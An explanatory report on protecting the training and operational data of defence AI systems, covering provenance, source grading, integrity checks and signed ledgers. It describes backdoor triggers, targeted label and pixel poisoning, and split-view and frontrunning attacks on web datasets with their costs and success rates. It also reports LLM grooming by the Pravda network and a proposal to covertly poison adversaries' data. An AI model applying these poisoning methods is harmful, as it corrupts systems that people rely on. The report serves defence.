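# Data provenance, integrity and access controls for training and operating defence AI systems

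## The data a defence AI system depends on, and how it can be compromised

Armed forces, intelligence agencies and their suppliers use defence AI systems for work such as recognising vehicles in drone video, merging sensor reports, planning supply and proposing targets. Most current systems use machine learning, in which a program derives the system's rules from examples instead of a programmer writing them. To secure this data, the system's owner therefore has to know where the examples came from, make sure nobody has altered them, and control who can read them. The same applies to the new data the system takes in during operation.

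Defence AI systems are already used in war. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) reports that, according to senior US officials, the Pentagon relied on the Maven Smart System, a program that fuses data and supports decisions, to identify top-priority targets in the air and missile campaign against Iran that began on 28 February 2026.

### How a model learns

In an invented example, a force wants software that names the vehicle in an aerial picture. The force has 1,048,576 images to train it on: 700,000 from its own drones, 250,000 from an ally, and 98,576 bought from a company that collects pictures from the web. One per cent of the images, about 10,486, show a rare air-defence vehicle, the one pilots most need to know about. Every image has a label naming the vehicle.

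The model is a mathematical function with a great many adjustable numbers, its parameters. It takes in an image as a grid of pixel values and returns a score for each type of vehicle. At the start the parameters are random and the scores are worthless. During training, a program feeds in images, measures how far the scores fall from the labels (the "loss"), and shifts every parameter a little in the direction that shrinks the loss. If xᵢ is an image, yᵢ its label, θ the parameters and n the number of images, the quantity to make small is the average loss

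L(θ) = (1/n) Σ ℓ(f(xᵢ; θ), yᵢ)

and each step of training is θ ← θ − η∇L(θ), where ∇L is the direction in which the loss rises fastest and η is a small step size.

That formula treats true and false labels alike, so every example influences the finished model's parameters. One image has about a millionth of the total influence across the recogniser's whole training set. But only 10,486 examples define the air-defence vehicle, and the web purchase contains more than nine times as many images. Someone who controlled a modest part of the purchase could therefore supply more images labelled as that vehicle than the force owns.

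After training, the parameters usually stay fixed, and the model processes new images that have no labels to check its output against. These inputs, which for the recogniser are live camera frames, are its operational data. A system built on a language model may also use retrieval, which means it fetches stored documents when it receives a question and bases its answer on them. A false document can therefore make the answer wrong without changing the model's parameters.

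### Who can touch the data

In CIGI's *Bytes and Battles* (2024), two researchers at the UN Institute for Disarmament Research list cleaning, labelling, storage, transfer, archiving and deletion as separate practices. Each gives someone another opportunity to handle the data. The main stages for the recogniser are set out below.

| Stage | What happens | Who can alter or read the data |
|---|---|---|
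| Collection | Drones, the ally and the web collector supply images; engineers copy them into one store | Drone crews, the ally's staff, the collector, and whoever runs the websites it copies |
| Labelling | People discard faulty images and name the vehicle in the rest | Labellers and the firm that employs them |
| Training | A program fits the parameters | Engineers, data-centre administrators, the supplier of any ready-made model the team starts from |
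| Testing | The team measures errors on images it held back | Testers, and anyone who can swap or read the held-back images |
| Deployment | The model runs on live camera feeds | Operators, network administrators, and the enemy in front of the camera |
| Updating | Field images and users' corrections go back into training | All of the above, plus every user whose correction becomes a label |

Hershkovitz (2026) writes in *Data Poisoning Primer*, a memorandum for Israel's Institute for National Security Studies, that collection is typically the most exposed stage because developers short of resources rely on outside data of uncertain reliability. Later stages can fail to catch tampering, because cleaning can remove the small irregularities that would have revealed it and a careful attacker leaves the model's test scores intact. For example, if the recogniser's held-back images have the same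 mix as its training set, it could misname every air-defence vehicle and still score 99% by getting everything else right.

Insiders are a threat at nearly every stage. Hershkovitz distinguishes employees with a grievance, who tend to do conspicuous damage, from those recruited by a foreign intelligence service, who are more likely to plant something small and wait.

### False, altered or exposed

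Data can be wrong at the source even if nobody has tampered with it. In a grave recent example, on 28 February 2026, a Tomahawk missile hit an elementary school in Minab, in southeastern Iran, and killed more than 170 people, most of them students, by Klare's account. The New York Times (2026) reported on 11 March that an ongoing military investigation had found the United States responsible, and that outdated targeting data may have caused the mistake. The United States had earlier classified the building as an Iranian naval facility. According to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which draws on LA Times reporting, an analyst noticed in 2019 that the site had changed but flagged it in a tool that had no link to the official target database. Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) treats the use of outdated intelligence as a failure to take all feasible precautions.

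If the preliminary findings hold, the record was wrong and would have misled a human planner as easily as a program. Stricter access controls on the database would not have corrected the error.

Enemies also deliberately falsify source data, and they can do so without breaking into a network. Defense One's *To China's war planners, AI is just another thing to deceive* (2025) describes an exercise at Zhurihe in the Gobi Desert in which one side scattered decoy guns and imitation unit signatures over the range. The other side, using sensors and AI-assisted targeting, fired on false targets and gave away its own positions in doing so. More than half of the attacking fire units were "destroyed".

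Data that was sound when recorded can also change afterwards. A disk fault may flip a few bits, an intruder may swap labels, or a web page may show one picture when a collector lists it and another when the buyer downloads it. The defender can detect such changes by comparing the data with a trusted earlier state. However, the Australian Cyber Security Centre's (2025) guidance on AI supply chains explains that checksums, hashes and signatures verify data only against its source and cannot detect changes made before publication. An image that was already false when the collector sold it will therefore pass every such check.

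The remaining failure is disclosure, when unauthorised people read the data. Theft is the obvious route, and the recogniser's 700,000 drone images would show a thief where the drones fly and how much detail their cameras can resolve. A trained model can also leak its training data. The Australian centre lists attacks that recover general features of the data ("model inversion"), establish whether a particular item was in it ("membership inference"), or extract the items themselves. These attacks can work even when the model no longer has access to the original files. A leak can also help an enemy plan an alteration. An enemy who learned which angles the 10,486 air-defence pictures cover would know which angles to disguise.

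Data poisoning is the deliberate insertion or alteration of data to make a model trained on it, or a system reading it, misbehave. It can belong to either of the first two failures, since a seller may deliver poisoned images or an intruder may poison good ones in storage. Some poisoning degrades a model's overall performance. Targeted poisoning, which spoils only chosen outputs, is more useful to an enemy. For instance, a bribed labeller might mark air-defence vehicles as lorries. In a subtler variant, the attacker leaves the labels correct and changes only the pixels, so that a person checking the image sees nothing wrong.

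A backdoor is a planted behaviour that appears only when a chosen trigger is present in the input. For example, a training set might contain images of air-defence vehicles with a particular mark painted on the roof, all labelled "lorry". The trained recogniser may identify unmarked vehicles correctly in every test and exercise, but report a lorry when an enemy crew paints that mark on a real air-defence vehicle. An attacker with access to the model file can get a similar result by editing the parameters directly, which specialists call model poisoning.

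### The joint guidance of May 2025

The common reference for protecting this data is *AI Data Security* (2025). The US National Security Agency's Artificial Intelligence Security Center wrote it with the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, the FBI, and the national cyber security centres of Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. It is for organisations that use AI in their daily operations, including the defence industrial base (the companies that supply the armed forces), owners of national security systems (the US government's military, intelligence and classified networks), federal civilian agencies, and operators of critical infrastructure.

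The agencies concentrate on three areas of risk. One is the data supply chain, meaning outside data and models that arrive bad or go bad after the organisation takes them in. Another is maliciously modified data. The last is data drift, a gradual change in what a system sees compared with what it learned from, which needs no enemy at all. Their ten recommended practices, in brief:

1. Use reliable sources and track provenance, the record of where data came from and who handled it.
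2. Verify integrity in storage and transit with checksums and cryptographic hashes, short codes computed from the data.
3. Digitally sign the original data and each revision.
4. Process data on trusted infrastructure, including hardware-isolated "secure enclaves".
5. Classify data by sensitivity and control access to it.
6. Encrypt data at rest, in transit and during processing.
7. Store data on certified devices.
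8. Use privacy-preserving techniques, such as masking personal details.
9. Erase drives securely before reuse or disposal.
10. Keep reassessing the risks.

The agencies also want new data and user feedback to meet the same security standard as training data, and to be verified each time any of it enters the model. This would close the gap shown in the last row of the table above, where a user's casual correction can become a label.

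The risk areas and the practices do not quite match. Practices 5 to 9 are largely about preventing disclosure, yet disclosure has no risk area of its own (model inversion is mentioned under malicious modification). The guidance is also general, applying to a logistics contractor as much as to a targeting cell, and the agencies' example of a high-stakes application is healthcare. Only the first of the ten practices bears directly on an error like the one at Minab, and only if tracking provenance includes carrying an analyst's correction into the database that planners use.

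### What is known about attacks

Official statements about how often adversaries poison training data can sound firmer than the evidence behind them. The Australian Cyber Security Centre wrote, in guidance that the NSA and several other agencies co-sealed, that joint reporting on AI data security had "confirmed" that adversaries are already doing this. It was probably referring to the May 2025 guidance from the NSA and its partners, which it helped to write. In that guidance, the agencies state that malicious actors use poisoning to corrupt training, but they name no incident, victim or culprit. Their evidence shows that poisoning is feasible. Investigations in 2023 found ways to insert false material into web-scale datasets, in some cases for as little as $60, and the agencies conclude that this is a viable threat, which is a weaker claim than "confirmed". The Australian centre also mentions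 2025 research that found several organisations had fallen victim, but it doesn't name them or describe what happened.

Hershkovitz's memorandum has the same problem. Its summary describes poisoning as "no longer a hypothetical vulnerability", but a later chapter says that attacks on the training stages of language models "remain largely theoretical" in deployed systems. Two of its four "real-world" cases are research. In one, Google DeepMind and ETH Zürich researchers showed in 2023 how an attacker could contaminate Wikipedia snapshots and the LAION image collection. In the other, from 2018, researchers corrupted data behind a model for dosing the blood thinner warfarin.

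The other two cases did happen in the open. In March 2016 Twitter users fed abuse to Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that learned from its conversations. Within 16 hours it was producing racist posts and Microsoft shut it down. The second case involves the Pravda network, a group of more than 180 Russian-linked false news sites. Investigators have counted over 1,900 links to it across 44 language editions of Wikipedia. The planting of those links is well documented, but Hershkovitz's further claim, that the operation successfully poisons the training data of commercial chatbots, has weak support. It relies on the chatbots giving no warning when asked about the network's content, which cannot establish what the models learned from. Neither case involves a military system, and public evidence that an enemy has poisoned a military model in service is hard to find.

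There is much better evidence of intent. Defense One reports that the People's Liberation Army (PLA) has a concept of "counter-AI warfare" that targets an opponent's data, algorithms and computing power together. *PLA Daily*, the army's newspaper, described it in May 2025, and a 2024 study by PLA researchers lists data pollution and backdoor insertion among the available techniques. The PLA has already used decoys in exercises. The evidence on poisoning is limited to doctrine and research papers, which show that Chinese officers are thinking about it but not whether they can do it.

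Adversaries also have more to attack each year as militaries adopt AI. *The Data Is the Target* (Bresnick and Probasco, 2026) argues that the spread of AI analysis makes data corruption possible as a military strategy, and points to the adoption of AI decision support by the United States, Russia, China and Israel. The argument is about incentives, which apply to China's rivals as well as to China. *China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul) reviewed thousands of PLA procurement requests from 2023 and 2024 and found the PLA seeking decision support, sensor enhancement and data fusion across every domain of warfare, so China is acquiring the same exposure.

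In Lieber Institute's *Data Poisoning as a Covert Weapon* (2025), published at West Point, Major Aaron Conti, a US Army lawyer, urges the United States to covertly poison adversaries' training data so that their drones misidentify American vehicles. Conti thinks the surest method, though also the riskiest, is a compromised engineer inside the adversary's own programme. Such an operation would need a presidential finding and notice to Congress. The article is a proposal and gives Conti's personal views. Conti says that planting agents in this way is "not hypothetical", but supports this with a statistic about how many Chinese doctoral students stay in the United States rather than an example of such an operation. Conti also first says that poisoning would ensure misidentification, then only that it would make it statistically more likely. A companion analysis by other lawyers, Lieber Institute's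 *Attacking Big Data*, examines whether a hypothetical American operation against China would be legal under the rule of non-intervention, and finds that the answer depends mostly on what the corruption is meant to achieve.

The shortage of known cases is only mildly reassuring, because the sponsor of the kind of operation Conti describes would never acknowledge it, and the victim of a well-made backdoor has nothing to report until someone shows the model the trigger. Conti considers the United States particularly vulnerable because its military draws on open-source, commercial and foreign-derived datasets. That description fits two parts of the recogniser's training set: the 98,576 images from the web collector and, more worryingly, the 250,000 from the ally.

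## Judging whether a source can be trusted

The vehicle recogniser's owner has to decide how far to trust three suppliers before any of their images reach the training program. Intelligence services have long made similar decisions about informants and intercepted messages. During the Second World War, British naval intelligence devised a system for grading them. NATO still uses a revised version, though the system suits single reports better than a set of a million images.

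### Grading the source and the report separately

Under the NATO system, an assessor gives each report a letter for the reliability of its source and a number for the credibility of its content. Dragos's *STANAG 2511* reproduces the definitions from the alliance's 2003 standard, which are shortened here.

| Letter | Source | Number | Information |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Completely reliable: tried and trusted | 1 | Confirmed by a different source |
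| B | Usually reliable: successful before, with some doubt in a particular case | 2 | Probably true: earlier reports make it likely, but nobody can guarantee that the sources are independent |
| C | Fairly reliable: used occasionally, some confidence | 3 | Possibly true: unconfirmed, but fits the known pattern |
| D | Not usually reliable: wrong more often than not | 4 | Doubtful: tends to conflict with the pattern |
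| E | Unreliable: worthy of no confidence | 5 | Improbable: contradicts earlier information |
| F | Cannot be judged: never used before | 6 | Cannot be judged: nothing to compare it with |

The assessor should grade the source and the report independently. A trusted informant can pass on a rumour that contradicts everything else known (A5), and a habitual liar can report a convoy that a satellite has also photographed (E1). Any source the service has not used before gets an F, which implies no criticism. In practice, people find it hard to keep the two grades separate. Their grades cluster on matching pairs such as B2, which suggests that they often judge a report by its source's reputation.

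American analysts also have to describe their sources in words. *Sourcing Requirements for Disseminated Analytic Products*, a directive from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the US intelligence agencies, lists what a description may need to cover: the age of the information, the source's access, motives and possible bias, the technical details of collection, and the chance that someone is deceiving the collector. ODNI's companion directive on analytic standards, *ICD 203*, repeats the list. The Federation of American Scientists' archive dates both directives to January 2015. Federal News Network reported that in December 2024 ODNI added a standard for citing public and commercial data, including the output of AI services, and told agencies to minimise the sharing of "unevaluated" open-source material.

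Two of ODNI's rules suit training data particularly well. Analysts should cite the most original source that has the information in usable form, and they must keep a record for at least a year of any source that might change, such as a web page.

### From single reports to a million images

The letter grade is easy to apply to datasets because one judgement can cover a whole delivery. The three suppliers might start with the grades below.

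| Supplier | Grade | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Own drones, 700,000 images | A2 | The force owns the cameras and can check pictures against flight logs, though a decoy will fool an honest camera |
| Ally, 250,000 images | B3 | The ally has a good record, but may have passed on pictures it bought or copied |
| Web collector, 98,576 images | F6 | The force has never used the firm, and nobody has yet compared its pictures with anything |

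Another assessor could fairly mark the force's own images down to B, since an outside firm labels them. The web collector is a middleman, and its pictures come from websites whose owners have their own motives. If the force follows ODNI's rule about original sources, it should ask where each batch came from and grade it on that basis. The same applies to any picture the ally did not take itself.

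The number grade is harder to transfer because each item needs its own. At one minute an image, grading the recogniser's whole training set would take about 17,500 hours, or almost nine years of one person's working time. The largest web collections hold over two billion images and would take more than 16,000 years. A small team can still check the images where an error would do the most harm. Grading the 10,486 air-defence images would take only 175 hours, so someone should look at every one.

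The credibility scale also rates a report as more credible when it fits the known pattern (a 3) than when it departs from it (a 4). An automatic filter built on the same principle would tend to accept poisoned images, because a careful attacker makes them fit the pattern. It would also tend to reject a genuine photograph of an air-defence vehicle under new camouflage, even though such a photograph is among the most useful for training the recogniser.

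There is one more difference. An analyst who reads "F6" discounts the report, whereas the usual training formula gives every example equal weight. Engineers can carry the grade into training by attaching a weight wᵢ to each image and minimising

L(θ) = Σ wᵢ ℓ(f(xᵢ; θ), yᵢ) / Σ wᵢ

Giving the 98,576 bought images a tenth of the normal weight helps less than one might hope, because together they still count for as much as 9,858 ordinary images, close to the size of the whole air-defence class.

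### Two cheap routes into a web collection

A website's good record is little reason to trust it if someone else now controls the site. Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) described two ways to exploit this kind of gap between a source's record and its current content in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*. The NSA and its partners warn of both in their joint guidance, and the $60 figure they give there comes from this paper.

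Many public image collections are lists of web addresses with captions, and each user downloads the pictures from those addresses. Website owners lose their domain names if they stop paying for them. Anyone who buys an expired name can put a different picture at the old address, and everyone who downloads the collection afterwards receives the new picture under the original caption. This attack is called split-view poisoning because the curator and the user see different content.

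Carlini and colleagues checked ten datasets for expired domains in 2022 and priced the domains in July 2023. They found that $60 a year would have bought control of at least 0.01% of each dataset, or about 41,000 images in LAION-400M. For $1,000, a buyer could have controlled between 0.02% and 0.79%, depending on the dataset. Older datasets were generally easier targets, but new ones were exposed too. A buyer could have controlled 0.1% of COYO-700M for under $1,000 on the day it was released, because some domains had lapsed during the nearly one year it took to collect the list.

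Altering such a small share of a dataset can be enough to corrupt a model. The researchers replaced 1,000 images, or 0.00025% of the total, in their own copy of LAION-400M and trained a model on the result. The model misclassified a chosen picture as intended in 60% of trials. Attacks meant to make a model flag a harmless picture as obscene worked more than 90% of the time. The experiments did not test whether an attack could hide a whole type of vehicle, which is what an enemy would want. The researchers also looked for signs that anyone had used the method on two of the datasets and found none. The closest match was a domain reseller showing advertisements.

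The other route, frontrunning, exploits the timing of dataset snapshots. Wikipedia publishes snapshots periodically, and many developers train on these instead of the live site. The snapshot program visited articles in a fixed order at a steady pace, so an attacker could predict when it would reach a given page, usually to within about half an hour. An edit made just before then would stay in the snapshot permanently, even if a volunteer soon removed it from the live page.

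Without making any edits, Carlini and colleagues estimated that 6.5% of malicious edits to English articles would have survived into a snapshot. They combined their timing predictions with 18 months of records showing how quickly volunteers undo vandalism. The estimate leaves out limits on editing speed and blocks on suspicious accounts, which would have lowered the total, but it also assumes only one attempt per article. Estimates for 35 other languages ranged from 0.95% to 25.3%. The joint guidance describes the 6.5% figure as "demonstrated" by industry analysis, which is rather strong for a passive estimate.

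These prices and percentages describe the web in 2022 and 2023, and some curators have since added safeguards. Six of the ten datasets now come with cryptographic hashes of their images, so users can discard any image that has changed. COYO-700M, the agencies' example of the $60 attack, is not among the six. Carlini and colleagues also added an optional hash check to the download tool that made about three-quarters of the requests they logged. Three large datasets that appeared after the team first released its findings still had no hashes.

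A strict hash check discards harmlessly altered images along with tampered ones, because website owners often resize or re-encode pictures for innocent reasons. Of 3.3 million images in a collection from 2018, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million matched the originals exactly.

For Wikipedia, the researchers proposed visiting articles in random order, or holding each snapshot back while volunteers review recent edits. Vandalism took 2.5 hours to detect on average, so a random order spread over 24 hours would protect about 90% of articles from a badly timed edit. Holding edits for a day instead of five minutes would raise the share that volunteers catch from 50% to 90%. Wikimedia's researchers acknowledged the weakness before the study appeared. There is little public sign that they changed the procedure, and in May 2025 the NSA and its partners still said the snapshots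 were taken at known times.

The force can avoid most of the split-view problem by buying image files instead of a list of web addresses. It would still depend on the collector having downloaded the right images.

### False pages written for machines to read

Some actors publish false material openly and wait for AI systems to pick it up. Researchers call this "LLM grooming", and the main suspected case is the Pravda network described earlier. Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025) reports that the network's sites publish nothing original, only material from Russian state media and pro-Kremlin influencers. Nukta cites figures from NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, showing that the network put out 3.6 million articles in 2024. Few people read them, and The Decoder cites traffic data showing fewer than 1,000 visitors a day to one of the sites. This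 low readership is one reason analysts suspect that the articles are meant for AI systems.

NewsGuard tested ten chatbots in early 2025 on 15 false stories that the Pravda network had spread, and the chatbots repeated the falsehoods more than 33% of the time. According to UNITED24 Media, a Ukrainian outlet, the testers put each story in an innocent, a leading and a malicious form, and seven chatbots cited Pravda articles directly.

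A later study in a Harvard journal found a much lower rate of disinformation than NewsGuard's 33%. According to a summary by UTS (2025), researchers working from Manchester and Bern gave four chatbots 13 prompts on Kremlin-linked themes. They found that 5% of the answers repeated disinformation and 8% referred to Kremlin-linked websites. The two results are compatible, because NewsGuard chose stories it knew the network was pushing, and some of its questions were designed to draw out a false answer. Its figure is therefore closer to a stress-test result than to the rate an ordinary user would see. Both studies tested chatbots that developers have since replaced.

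They also disagree about the cause. A chatbot that cites a Pravda article has probably retrieved it in a live web search rather than learned it in training. The Harvard study attributes this to scarcity, since a search returns whatever exists when reputable outlets have written nothing on a subject. PULSE-Z quotes similar evidence given to the UK parliament by Nina Jankowicz, a disinformation researcher, who said that coverage of Ukraine had thinned out and that the network was filling the gap quickly.

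The scarcity explanation offers little comfort to military users, who may need to ask about a particular village, bridge or unit that reputable outlets seldom cover. A planning assistant with access to the open web could retrieve the false page first, whether or not anyone had "groomed" its model.

### Choosing what to accept

The simplest policy is to take data only from authoritative sources, as the NSA and its partners advise wherever possible. The Australian Cyber Security Centre likewise calls avoiding unknown sources simple but effective. But this policy limits the data's coverage. If the force's drones have rarely photographed the air-defence vehicle in snow, refusing outside pictures leaves the recogniser poor at identifying it in winter. Authoritative sources can also be wrong: if the preliminary findings hold, the outdated record behind the Minab strike was in an official database.

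Where no authority exists, a developer can check whether several sources agree. For material crawled from the open web, the NSA and its partners suggest trusting a picture and its caption only if the pair appears on many different websites, so that an attacker would have to corrupt many of them. This method works best when the websites' errors are independent. Suppose each of three websites mislabels a vehicle one time in ten. All three will be wrong one time in a thousand (0.1³) if they err independently, but one time in ten if two of them copied the third.

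Sites often copy one another, and an attacker can arrange for them to do so. *The Pravda Network and its Impacts on Large Language Models*, a student research project at the University of Michigan, describes over 100 near-identical sites, which a program that counts domains would treat as independent sources. NATO's scale guards against this error by reserving a rating of 1 for information confirmed by a different source. An assessor can apply the same rule to images by tracing each to its earliest appearance, treating near-duplicates as one item, and checking whether the sites share an owner. Ten sites carrying the same photograph are evidence only that it was copied. Two labellers at separate firms who identify the vehicle in the photograph without seeing each other's answers give better evidence of what it shows.

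A buyer can also make the supplier vouch for the data. The NSA and its partners urge users to consider requiring a formal certificate that a dataset or model is free from "known compromised data". Because this covers only known problems, a supplier can sign it honestly and still deliver a backdoor that nobody has discovered, and skilled attackers design backdoors to avoid discovery. The agencies want a stronger assurance from dataset curators, who should certify, as far as they can, that a collection held nothing malicious or inaccurate when they published it. But no curator can know that about a billion items, and the web domains hosting them may change hands the following week.

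A certificate is more useful when it describes work the buyer can check. It could name the exact files, the origin of each batch, the filters the supplier ran and the test results. The agencies also recommend this kind of evidence, though they call filtering at web scale "a best-effort endeavor". In the Atlantic Council's *Securing data in the AI supply chain* (2025), Justin Sherman points out that access controls and encryption do not stop poisoned training data that arrives through approved channels. He proposes a "know your supplier" check, borrowed partly from finance, in which the buyer investigates who owns the supplier, whether it is malicious or open to outside pressure, and how well it protects its data. Contracts can make some of these checks enforceable.

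Pre-trained models raise the same questions with less to inspect. Many teams adapt a model that another organisation trained, using their own images, so they inherit the effects of data they have never seen. The NSA and its partners want developers of such models to state their data sources and certify that none of the data is known to be compromised, and they advise caution with any model that lacks these assurances. The Australian centre recommends models with published lists of training sources and known limitations. It also warns that a model file can carry malicious code that runs when someone opens it, and that such files have passed security checks on popular sharing sites. File formats that store only numbers avoid most of that danger, but they don't show what the model has learned. If an unfamiliar developer provides no record of a model's training data, the model deserves an F on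 the NATO scale, however well it performs.

Instead of obtaining photographs from a supplier, the force could use a program to generate synthetic images of the air-defence vehicle from a three-dimensional design, with a correct label every time. But the images would show only what the designers already knew about the vehicle, and if the generator is a trained model, the force would have to judge that model's training data as a source. Synthetic images also cannot corroborate the real ones they are based on, because they are a kind of copy. The Australian centre advises preferring real data, or giving it more weight, because generation can introduce bias, though it sees a use for synthetic data where the originals are too sensitive to share.

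### Quarantine before admission

Whatever the grade, new data should wait outside the main system. The Australian centre recommends storing it on dedicated, isolated machines and scanning it automatically for malicious content, poisoning and watermarks before anyone moves it. The NSA and its partners add that the buyer should not store suspicious data, and should digitally sign the dataset when taking it in. Together with the grading described above, this gives a workable procedure:

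1. Identify the supplier, its owners and the origin of each batch, and give each origin a letter.
2. Obtain the files themselves, with the supplier's hashes if it publishes any, and copy them to an isolated machine.
3. Scan for malicious code, damaged files and near-duplicates, including copies of images the force already holds.
4. Have people inspect every item in the classes that matter most and a random sample of the rest. Statistical filters can help to choose suspicious items.
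5. Admit the batch, admit part of it, ask the supplier for more evidence, or refuse it.
6. Record the grade and the reasons, then sign what goes in.

Sampling catches widespread tampering much better than targeted tampering. If b of N images are bad and reviewers inspect n at random, the chance that the sample contains at least one bad image is roughly

P = 1 − (1 − n/N)ᵇ

If reviewers inspect 3,000 of the 98,576 bought images, chosen at random, and 99 of the full set are bad, they have about a 95% chance of finding at least one bad image. If only ten are bad, the chance falls to about 27%, and they would have to inspect about 25,500 images to raise it back to 95%. These figures assume that reviewers recognise a bad image when they see it, which they won't if the attacker has changed only pixels that people do not notice.

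Hershkovitz argues that the practical aim is to know how far to trust data, since perfect trust is impossible. For the recogniser, the force might accept the pictures the ally took itself and hold back any whose origin the ally cannot state. It might accept the web collector's images of ordinary vehicles but refuse every one labelled as the air-defence vehicle. That last rule would miss the painted-roof backdoor described earlier, which relied on air-defence vehicles labelled "lorry", so someone would also have to check the bought images labelled "lorry".

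## Recording where data came from and what was done to it

A grade such as B3 depends on facts like who took the pictures, which firm labelled them and how an engineer resized them. Six months after a delivery, everyone may have forgotten these facts, so a provenance record keeps them with the data. According to *Prov-dm*, the data model behind the World Wide Web Consortium's (W3C) standard for such records, their purpose is to let people judge the data's quality and trustworthiness.

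### One image from camera to model

The record should let an investigator trace a model back to every image it was trained on, and trace an image forward to every model that used it. An invented record for one of the recogniser's drone images might look like this.

| Entry | Time (UTC) | Activity | Input and output | Who did it | Equipment, software and terms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14 March 2026, 09:42 | Capture | Scene → image A | Drone crew 4 | Camera 0882, firmware 3.1; position and altitude; owned by the force, any military use |
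| 2 | 16 March, 10:15 | Crop | A → image B | Engineer 31 | CropTool 2.4; 640 × 640 pixels, corner at (1210, 844) |
| 3 | 18 March, 13:20 | Label | B → label L1, "lorry" | Labeller 208, who works for a subcontractor | Labelling guide, version 5 |
| 4 | 2 April, 08:00 | Training | B, L1 and the rest of dataset D7 → model R3 | Training team | Training code 1.9, settings file 12 |

Each entry would also contain a cryptographic hash of the output.

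If labeller 208 turns out to have taken bribes, a search for that number finds every label to recheck. If CropTool 2.4 had a fault that cut off rooftops, a search for the version number finds the damaged images. The link in entry 4 shows which model to withdraw. The terms of use also matter, because an ally may lend pictures for training without allowing a contractor to keep them.

The record for the web collector's pictures can only start with what the firm supplies: the web address, the download time, the licence and any earlier processing. The NSA and its partners treat missing metadata as a security risk in itself, because engineers misread data when they don't know how it was collected. They advise checking that metadata is complete and consistent before training.

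Getting every person and program to write an entry every time is much harder than storing the entries. Three entries for each of the recogniser's 1,048,576 images, at 500 bytes an entry, take up only about 1.6 gigabytes.

### Adding entries instead of changing them

The agencies recommend a signed, append-only ledger, a database in which people can add entries but not change old ones. An engineer who resizes, crops or flips an image and keeps the result should store the new version as a new entry and document the change. Temporary changes, such as flips that the training program makes in memory and then discards, don't need their own entries, but saving the settings that produced them is still sensible.

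Overwriting a record destroys evidence. If image B had replaced image A, a reviewer who suspected that the crop had removed a radar mast could no longer check the original. Overwriting a label to correct it would also destroy evidence. If a reviewer decides on 20 April that the picture shows an air-defence vehicle, they add entry 5, with a new label for future use, and leave entry 3 unchanged. Anyone reading the ledger can then see that model R3 learned from a wrong label, and who wrote it.

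To make secret changes detectable, the software ties each entry to the one before. If eₖ is the content of entry k, H is the hash function and ∥ means "joined to", the software computes

hₖ = H(eₖ ∥ hₖ₋₁)

and the owner signs the latest value. Suppose an accomplice of labeller 208 later changes "lorry" in entry 3 to hide the mistake. That changes h₃, and therefore h₄ and h₅, so the recomputed final value no longer matches the signed one.

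An administrator who holds the signing key could recompute the whole chain and sign the false version. The agencies want a database that no single entity can manipulate undetected, and the owner's signature alone doesn't achieve that, so someone outside the administrator's control has to keep a copy of the latest hash. If the force sends it to an independent inspector every night, the administrator can rewrite only the entries added since the last delivery without being detected.

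Before each training run, the team should also verify the database's certificate, a signed statement of which key belongs to the database's owner. If the check fails, the agencies say to abort the training and audit the whole database for modifications. The certificate may simply have expired, but someone may also have substituted another database, or the owner may have withdrawn a stolen key, and the training program cannot distinguish these cases. Aborting wastes some computing time, but training on altered data can ruin the whole model, because engineers cannot reliably remove a bad example's influence afterwards. A valid certificate shows only whose key was used to sign the database, so the program must still compare the images with their hashes.

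The agencies accept that owners may need to delete old material. An append-only ledger can mostly accommodate this if it holds only descriptions and hashes, with the images in a separate store. When the ally withdraws a picture, the force erases the file and adds an entry giving the date, authority and reason, and the chain still verifies. Personal details need more care because the law may require the force to erase them too. Entry 3 therefore uses "labeller 208", and a separate list, which the force can erase, links the number to a name. Deleting a picture doesn't remove its effect on R3, but entry 4 identifies R3 as a model to consider retraining.

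### What each format can express

The force, its ally and its contractors need a common format to exchange these records. None of the four formats worth comparing covers everything in the sample record, and they overlap less than their names suggest.

| Format | What it describes | What it can express | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| W3C provenance model | Any item, activity or person | Long chains across many tools, such as "this crop came from that image" | How a step computed its result; signatures |
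| Content Credentials | One media file | Who or what made the file, when, and with which edits, under a digital signature | Whether the scene was real; which models trained on the file |
| AI bill of materials (G7 elements) | A whole AI system | Its models, datasets, suppliers, software and security measures | The history of a single image or label |
| TAIBOM | Datasets, code and the models made from them | Signed links from a dataset to the parameters trained on it | Whether the data was sound when someone signed it |

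The basic types in the W3C model are entities, activities and agents. According to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), relations between them include "used", "wasGeneratedBy" and "wasAttributedTo". In entry 2, the crop used image A, image B wasGeneratedBy the crop, and image B wasAttributedTo engineer 31. *CompProv Produces Machine Readable Graphs Encoding Microscopic Algebraic Provenance for Reproducible Computation* (2026) points out that this vocabulary covers what a pipeline did but not how any stage computed its result. A reader can see that a crop took place but must rerun the tool to confirm that it was correct, so entry 2 includes the version and coordinates. *Provenance Tracking in Large-Scale Machine Learning Systems* (2025) finds that most machine-learning frameworks write provenance in proprietary formats rather than a W3C format, although converters exist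 for some of them.

An AI bill of materials lists what an AI system is made from. In May 2026 the G7 Cybersecurity Working Group (2026) published the minimum elements for such a bill, grouped into seven clusters. For each dataset, the bill should give the origin, creator, collection method, processing and labelling steps, licence, hash and sensitivity, including whether it contains national-security data. For each model, it should give a hash and the lineage, such as the earlier model it was fine-tuned from. The bill's author signs it and enters "unknown" for any model hash they cannot compute. These elements supplement those for ordinary software in CISA's *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)* (2026).

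The G7 elements are voluntary, and the group says that a bill alone is "not sufficient" without tools that act on it, such as vulnerability scanners. Allan Friedman, who led the US government's work on software bills until July 2025, liked many of the clusters but told Infosecurity Magazine (*Global Cyber Agencies Issue New SBOMs for AI Guidance*) that many were hard to measure or define across organisations. The elements are also too coarse for the recogniser. One hash over dataset D7 would show that something had changed, but not which of a million images, and a description of "labelling steps" need not mention labeller 208. The Australian Cyber Security Centre still tells organisations to require a bill or its equivalent, and a buyer who has one at least knows what to ask about.

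*TAIBOM* (Safronov, McCaigue and colleagues, 2025) proposes a "trusted" bill of materials that adds signed links between components. A signed description of each dataset goes into a "data pack". The pack and the training code together define a trained system, which produces the parameters, and the deployed system refers back to those parameters. Each component has its own hash and signature, so a checker can trace the recogniser in the field back to D7.

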